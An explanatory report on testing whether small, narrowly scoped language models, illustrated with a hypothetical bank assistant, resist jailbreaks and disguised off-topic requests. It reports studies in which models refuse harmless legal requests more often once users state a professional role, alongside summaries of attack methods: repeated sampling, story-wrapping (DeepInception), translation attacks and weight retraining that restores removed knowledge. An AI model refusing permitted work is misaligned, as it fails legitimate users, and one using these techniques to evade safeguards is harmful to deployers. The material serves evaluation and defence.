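The Chinese video company Kuaishou has published some results of attacks on small models built for a narrow job. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (Gan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that play characters in a game and can run on a single consumer graphics card. A system prompt describes each character's personality, way of speaking and limits. For example, a medieval blacksmith shouldn't know how to debug Python.

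They trained the models on simulated conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 25 characters, each with one version for male players and another for female players, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model played ten types of user. Before some of the user's turns, the software gave the Qwen model a hidden instruction, such as to change the subject, make typing mistakes or attack the character. The training data therefore included attacks and Claude's responses to them.

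Training began with supervised fine-tuning on these conversations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies for correct formatting, moderate length and not repeating earlier lines, but not for refusing. Finally, the original model learned to imitate the trained one, so that it would pick up the role-playing without losing its general abilities.

Gan and colleagues tested the results by sending single messages and having a judge mark each reply pass or fail. The table gives the pass rates in percent. M2-HER is a commercial role-playing model from another Chinese company, MiniMax.

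| Model | Resisted attacks | Avoided politics | Refused sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 42.49 | 81.95 | 95.20 |
| 8B, after fine-tuning | 73.51 | 97.74 | 97.87 |
| 8B, final | 79.37 | 97.39 | 97.87 |
| 4B, before training | 31.53 | 63.90 | 90.99 |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 70.90 | 93.22 | 97.19 |
| 4B, final | 71.35 | 95.32 | 98.11 |
| M2-HER | 66.19 | 78.37 | 94.14 |

The attacks in the first column used leading language or loopholes in the character's description to try to make the model act out of character or abandon the role-play altogether. Only abandoning the role-play is clearly a failure of scope. Gan and colleagues count both a blacksmith who gives away a secret and one who writes Python as failures, and don't report the two kinds separately. They also don't give the number of attacks or any examples, so the share that concerned scope is unknown.

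Even so, the test is useful evidence about training small models because it compares instruction alone with instruction and training together. The untrained models had the same character descriptions as the trained ones, plus a limit on reply length. Training more than halved the failure rate, from 57.5% to 20.6% for the larger model and from 68.5% to 28.7% for the smaller one. Nearly all of the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

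Lei and colleagues' fine-tuning had the opposite effect on a 4-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family. After the training, the model refused hardly any off-topic requests. Learning many policies at once may not be the reason, because Kuaishou's models learned from 50 different system prompts and still improved.

A better explanation may be how well the training replies matched the system prompt. Lei and colleagues generated their in-scope answers by running the model without a system prompt. In the Kuaishou data, Claude's replies followed the character description, and Gan and colleagues deleted any trait that a conversation never displayed. The amount of data may matter too. If every character met every type of user, Kuaishou had about 10,000 conversations of 5 to 25 turns each, compared with Lei and colleagues' 2,000 examples. A bank that trains BankHelper should probably keep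 its real system prompt in the training data and check that every sample reply obeys it.

The attack scores probably overstate how well the models would resist a persistent user. The same company designed the attacks for training and for testing, and the report gives no measure of how similar they were. Each test was also a single message that nobody revised after a refusal, even though the training conversations were much longer. At a failure rate of 20.6%, at least one of five independent attempts would get past the larger model more than two-thirds of the time.

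Gan and colleagues had a simulated player check, over several turns, whether the model displayed the traits it was supposed to. On the game's own characters, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 85.1 to 92.1. They didn't measure over-refusal directly. A model that had started refusing everything would have done badly on this test, but a model that refused one legitimate request in twenty might not have.

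Another result suggests that learning to resist attacks in one setting doesn't make a model more careful in others. Gan and colleagues also ran a standard test of tool use, in which a model calls software functions to carry out tasks. In part of this test, none of the available tools fits the request, and the model passes if it doesn't call one. The 8-billion-parameter model passed 79.7% of the time before training but only 9.0% after fine-tuning, the step that had made it much better at resisting attacks. The third stage of training brought the pass rate back to 81.6% without lowering resistance to attacks. If BankHelper could activate cards itself, the bank would want to run both tests after every round of training.

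A bank starting today might also gain less from this kind of training. Gan and colleagues repeated it on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model with 9 billion parameters, and didn't get stable improvements. They attribute this to the newer model already being very good at staying in character and to their training data being outdated. They don't report how well that model resisted attacks.

Kuaishou's report includes an attack test. Cooray and colleagues trained nine small models for bank customer service but didn't score refusals. Two reports are far too few to estimate how often builders test for attacks. Neither team reports how often its models refuse plain off-topic requests, such as physics questions, though that would be the easiest number to collect.

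### When a small model refuses the people it should help

Builders who worry only about attacks can end up with an assistant that refuses its own users' legitimate requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) studied such refusals in criminal law, where confidentiality encourages courts and lawyers to run small models on their own machines. They sent 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful to each of four ordinary models, which had up to about 8 billion parameters and no scope training.

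They sent each request on its own, then with an opening line in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel for a national supreme court. They adapted the supreme court line from prompts that a real court uses. For comparison, they tried a typical jailbreak opening that tells the model its restrictions no longer apply. The table shows the percentage of the English requests that each model refused.

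| Model | Request alone | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7 | 15.2 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Lawyers who explained who they were got more refusals than people who gave no explanation. With Gemma and Apertus, they even got more refusals than someone openly trying to remove the model's restrictions. Qwen refused almost nothing in any condition.

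Kucherenko and colleagues summarise the effect as a 2- to 20-fold increase, which overstates most of these results. In English, refusals by Llama, Gemma and Apertus rose about 1.4- to 2.6-fold. The larger increases come from particular models, topics and languages. For instance, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French with the supreme court line, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German.

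The same thing happened with real documents for two of the models. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. Llama refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the supreme court line and 69.0% with it. The English paragraphs were presumably machine translations, since the court doesn't publish its judgments in English. Llama's increase was much smaller in French and German. Apertus refused 1.1% of the French paragraphs without the line and 19.3% with it. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of the paragraphs either way, so a court could avoid most of the problem by choosing its model carefully.

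The cause isn't settled. Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that models already come close to refusing requests about crime, and that adding a claim of authority leads them to refuse some of these requests. Safety training could contribute, since people who write jailbreaks often claim a profession or special permission, and a model may learn to treat the claim itself as a reason to refuse. Nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

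These refusals depend on whether a request is harmful, not whether it is off-topic. A question about activating a card is clearly harmless, so BankHelper may answer it as readily for a lawyer as for anyone else. Questions about fraud or large cash deposits are closer to the requests it would refuse.

Scope training could create a similar problem. If the bank adds disguised requests to the refusal data, many will probably feature auditors, managers and other people with official reasons for asking. A small model could learn to refuse anyone who mentions such a role, including customers who do so honestly, such as an executor who asks how to check the balance of a dead relative's account or an accountant who asks about a client's fees. The bank can test for this by adding mentions of these roles to ordinary banking questions and comparing how often BankHelper refuses with and without them.

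## What may be claimed when robustness was not measured

Suppose BankHelper refuses 99% of a large set of plain off-topic questions chosen by the bank. Even if the 99% is accurate, it doesn't justify telling the bank's board that the assistant is secure against misuse, because someone trying to misuse BankHelper would choose different questions.

A model can refuse almost all plain off-topic questions and still answer many disguised ones. With only a system prompt to restrict it, Qwen-3 8B refused 98.96% of Lei and colleagues' plain off-topic questions but answered 54% of the disguised ones. The 98.96% comes from 3,351 questions, so its margin of sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. Asking more plain questions would have narrowed that margin without revealing the model's weakness to disguised ones.

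An attacker needs only one wording that works, and nobody can test every possible wording. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are far more possible 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave.

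### What a test with no successes rules out

A tester who tries attacks and sees none succeed still can't conclude that the success rate is zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time.

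| Attempts, all of which failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n. The tree search against Mistral-7B covered only 10 requests per category, so even if the attack had failed on all 10, it could still work a quarter of the time.

These bounds apply only to attacks from the same source as the test. If all 256 attempts were physics questions inside stories about bank audits, the 1.2% bound doesn't apply to requests for poems, or to physics questions inside other kinds of stories. The attempts must also be independent. If a bank makes 256 requests from ten story templates, success may depend almost entirely on the template. In that case, the bank has tested something closer to ten attacks than 256, and the bound should be closer to 26%.

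### What repeated attempts add

At a success rate of 2% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success. If a tester makes 256 attempts and all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, which would give the same attacker about a 44% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the chance over 50 attempts is below 5%, a tester would need about 2,900 independent attempts without a success.

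Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much testing each request only once can miss. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, and none succeeded on the first try by any of their three judging methods. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged. They left the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, at 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

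Searching the replies for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, meaning every request had at least one success. The rate was 80% when a trained classifier judged the replies and 50% when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model did. The 100% is far too high, because some of the replies without a refusal phrase were incoherent. From an informal reading, the researchers estimated the rate at about 42%.

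The two results are compatible. Fifty failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 5.8%, and a rate of 0.7% on every request would give about a 50% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. BankHelper could likewise refuse every physics question the first time and still answer many of them if a customer keeps resending them.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

The 64% figure is based on the assumption that every request has the same 2% chance of being answered on each attempt. In practice, some requests are much easier to get answered than others, and very different mixes of easy and hard requests can average 2%. The table shows three invented cases, each with a 2% success rate on the first attempt.

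| How the 2% arises | Requests answered within 50 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 64% | Nearly 100% |
| Chances vary from request to request | 31% | 61% |
| 2% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

The middle row uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The share of requests answered within N attempts is then:

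1 − [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The table uses α = 0.2 and β = 9.8. For large N, the share of requests still unanswered shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), much more slowly than when every request has the same chance of being answered.

So applying the simple formula to an average rate exaggerates what plain repetition achieves. But a tester who tries to correct for this by estimating a separate rate for each request can underestimate the effect of repetition. Feng and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1 8B by randomly changing letters and capitals in harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, the request-by-request method predicted that 65% of requests would succeed within 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was 88%. One reason is that the method assigns a success rate of zero to a request that failed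 100 times, when the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

Across all the tested combinations of attack, model and judge, that method's average error was 12 points, compared with 1.7 for the beta model. The tests used harmful requests, so these numbers won't apply to BankHelper, but a bank could use the beta model on its own results. It would have to send each request many times instead of sending more requests once each.

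If BankHelper always gives the same reply to the same message, sending that message 50 times tests no more than sending it once. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of different replies to each request by the number of attempts. The result is near 1 when nearly every attempt produced a different reply, and near zero when the tester mostly repeated the same experiment.

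None of these formulas describes an attacker who learns from refusals, whose tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A bank can choose a narrower claim than "secure" and test for it.

| Claim about BankHelper | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It behaves well with ordinary users | Refusal rates on plain off-topic requests, including kinds that supplied no refusals in training, and on genuine banking questions |
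| It resists known published jailbreaks | Results for each attack on a named and dated list, with off-topic requests in place of harmful ones and the bank's own system prompt |
| It resists an adaptive attacker who has N attempts | The share of requests that skilled attackers get answered within N attempts, when they can revise their wording after each reply |
| It resists an attacker who holds the weights | The same share after the attackers have retrained the model or altered its activations, with the amount of data and computing they used |

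Yang and colleagues' 95% refusal rate on plain off-topic questions, for example, supports only the claim about ordinary users. Whichever claim the bank makes, it also needs results on genuine banking questions to rule out over-refusal.

A claim about adaptive attackers has to include the number of attempts, which can change even the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another small model: one that repeatedly rewrites the request, and DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of science fiction. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time and DeepInception 32% when rewriting was allowed up to 25 replies from the model and DeepInception only one. With at most five replies each, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The second comparison also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole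 reversal.

The claim also needs to include how the testers judged whether an attack succeeded. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a search for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, but the Qwen judge gave 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they checked, the model had only translated the request back into English. A bank that used the phrase search could report many successful jailbreaks that had not occurred.

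### When the attacker has the weights

Developers often release small models for anyone to download, and a small model may run on the user's own phone or laptop. In both cases, an attacker can change the model itself. Che and colleagues measured how much this helps an attacker, using versions of Llama-3-8B.

In their main experiment, they used eight methods to make the model lose its knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, then tried to bring that knowledge back. One method, circuit breakers, which Yunis and colleagues adapted for scope, lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best of five attacks that changed only the input raised accuracy to 28%, while the best of six attacks on the model's weights or activations raised it to 66%.

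The retraining attacks were small, using at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Only one method held up reasonably well against retraining, and it had damaged the model so badly that the output was often not fluent.

Che and colleagues also attacked eight versions of the model that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. All were vulnerable to attacks on the weights or activations. Nobody seems to have run these attacks on a small model trained to stay in scope, but there is little reason to expect it to resist them better. Scope training isn't meant to remove the model's knowledge of physics, and Nikolić and colleagues' retraining attack recovered most of the maths ability that refusals had blocked.

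If BankHelper runs inside a phone app, the bank should treat scope refusal as a default setting that a skilled user can turn off. The bank shouldn't claim resistance to an attacker who holds the weights unless it has tested for it.

Testing a model by attacking its weights can also be useful to a bank that keeps the model on a server. In the biology experiment, the better of two kinds of retraining did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as secret attacks from the UK's AI Security Institute on 60. Retraining therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve. For scope refusal, the estimate would probably be close to 100%, which is too cautious to help a bank choose between two models.

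### What security guidance and the law add

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its current list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, released in August. The definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* covers any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. A disguised physics question fits that definition, but the ten categories in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* don't include off-topic answers as a separate risk.

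Practitioners rank prompt injection first even though it wouldn't make the top ten by number of recorded incidents. OWASP explains that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if most successful injections did too little damage for anyone to record them.

OWASP's advice applies whichever explanation is right. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it recommends designing the system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list, describes this as "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled". On this view, a high refusal rate is welcome, but the system's safety shouldn't depend on it.

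Lei and colleagues write that the US standards institute NIST and the EU AI Act also identify operating out of scope as a critical vulnerability. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is voluntary guidance. The AI Act is binding law, but its duties depend on what a system does, so a bank has to check which apply to BankHelper. A bank that follows either the framework or the Act still has to measure how often disguised requests succeed before making any claim about robustness.

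### When an unmeasured refusal is good enough

Many deployers will say they don't need to know how well their model resists jailbreaks. If the worst a jailbreak can produce is a free poem, a week of attack testing may cost more than generating the poems. This is a good argument for BankHelper as described so far, since it can't move money or look up accounts. The bank can reasonably skip measuring BankHelper's resistance to attack, provided it doesn't claim that BankHelper is resistant, but it still has to check that BankHelper doesn't refuse real customers.

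Limits outside the model make the argument stronger, because they apply no matter what the model writes. OWASP recommends giving a model as few tools, functions and permissions as possible, and limiting how many requests each user can send. If BankHelper has no tool for making transfers, no prompt can get it to make one. If each account can send only 20 messages a day, nobody can use BankHelper to power a coding tool.

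A quota limits computing costs much better than it limits embarrassment. At a 2% success rate, a customer who makes 20 independent attempts has a 33% chance of at least one success, and twenty such customers would almost certainly get at least one embarrassing screenshot. A bank that is more concerned about embarrassment than computing costs therefore can't rely on a quota.

The reply fails once the assistant can do something valuable. Suppose the bank lets BankHelper refund a $25 fee when a customer has a good reason. If 2% of undeserved requests succeed, 1,000 of them would cost the bank about $500. With a jailbreak template that always works, they would cost $25,000. Scope training is also unlikely to help, because a refund is a banking subject. The bank can limit the loss with ordinary code that allows, say, one refund per account per year, regardless of what the model agrees to.

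The same approach applies to access to records. If the software gives BankHelper only the logged-in customer's records, the model can't reveal another customer's balance, even if a jailbreak succeeds. If the model chooses which account to look up, its refusal may be the only protection for other customers' records. The bank should then change the software before spending money on measuring how well the refusal holds up.

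Limits on a model's tools and data don't prevent harm caused by its words alone. Air Canada's liability came from what its chatbot wrote, and BankHelper could cause similar trouble by recommending a loan. For requests that could lead to such replies, the bank has to either measure how often attacks succeed or have something other than the model check the reply before the customer sees it.

### A test that a small team can run

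A useful test needs about three people for a day, plus some time to prepare the questions. The model should have the same system prompt, filters and temperature as the live assistant. The team needs four sets of requests:

- 100 genuine customer questions, some from people who mention a role such as executor or accountant
- 100 plain off-topic questions of at least ten kinds, half of which supplied no refusals in training
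- the same 100 off-topic questions in disguise, with at least 20 different disguises and a person checking that each version still asks for the same thing
- 60 off-topic requests for people to attack by hand, chosen to match what the bank fears, such as homework, code, insulting poems and loan recommendations

A program can send the first three sets. For the last set, three people who didn't build the assistant take 20 requests each and try to get it to answer them through the ordinary chat window. They get up to 20 attempts per request and can change their approach after every reply. At a minute per attempt, this takes each person less than seven hours. Successful prompts should stay out of the training data until the bank has finished testing.

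Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unmodified requests the same number of attempts as the attack. The program should therefore also send each of the 60 requests 20 times unmodified. If BankHelper answers ten of them under attack and nine after simple repetition, the attackers' skill added very little. A person should read every reply that a judge model doesn't label as a refusal, and a sample of the replies it does label as refusals.

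The team should count each request as one test, because the 20 attempts at it are too closely related to count separately. If the attackers fail on all 60 requests, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per request is about 5%. If they succeed on six, the measured rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 19%. Both bounds apply only to similar requests and to attackers of similar skill who get 20 attempts per request.

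If six of the attacks succeeded, the bank could write: "Three testers who had not built BankHelper got it to answer 6 of 60 off-topic requests, using the chat window and up to 20 attempts per request. BankHelper also refused 3 of 100 genuine banking questions."

A bank that tested BankHelper only on plainly worded questions can still publish an accurate claim: "BankHelper refused 99 of 100 plainly worded off-topic questions, and we have not tested it against people who try to get around its refusals."
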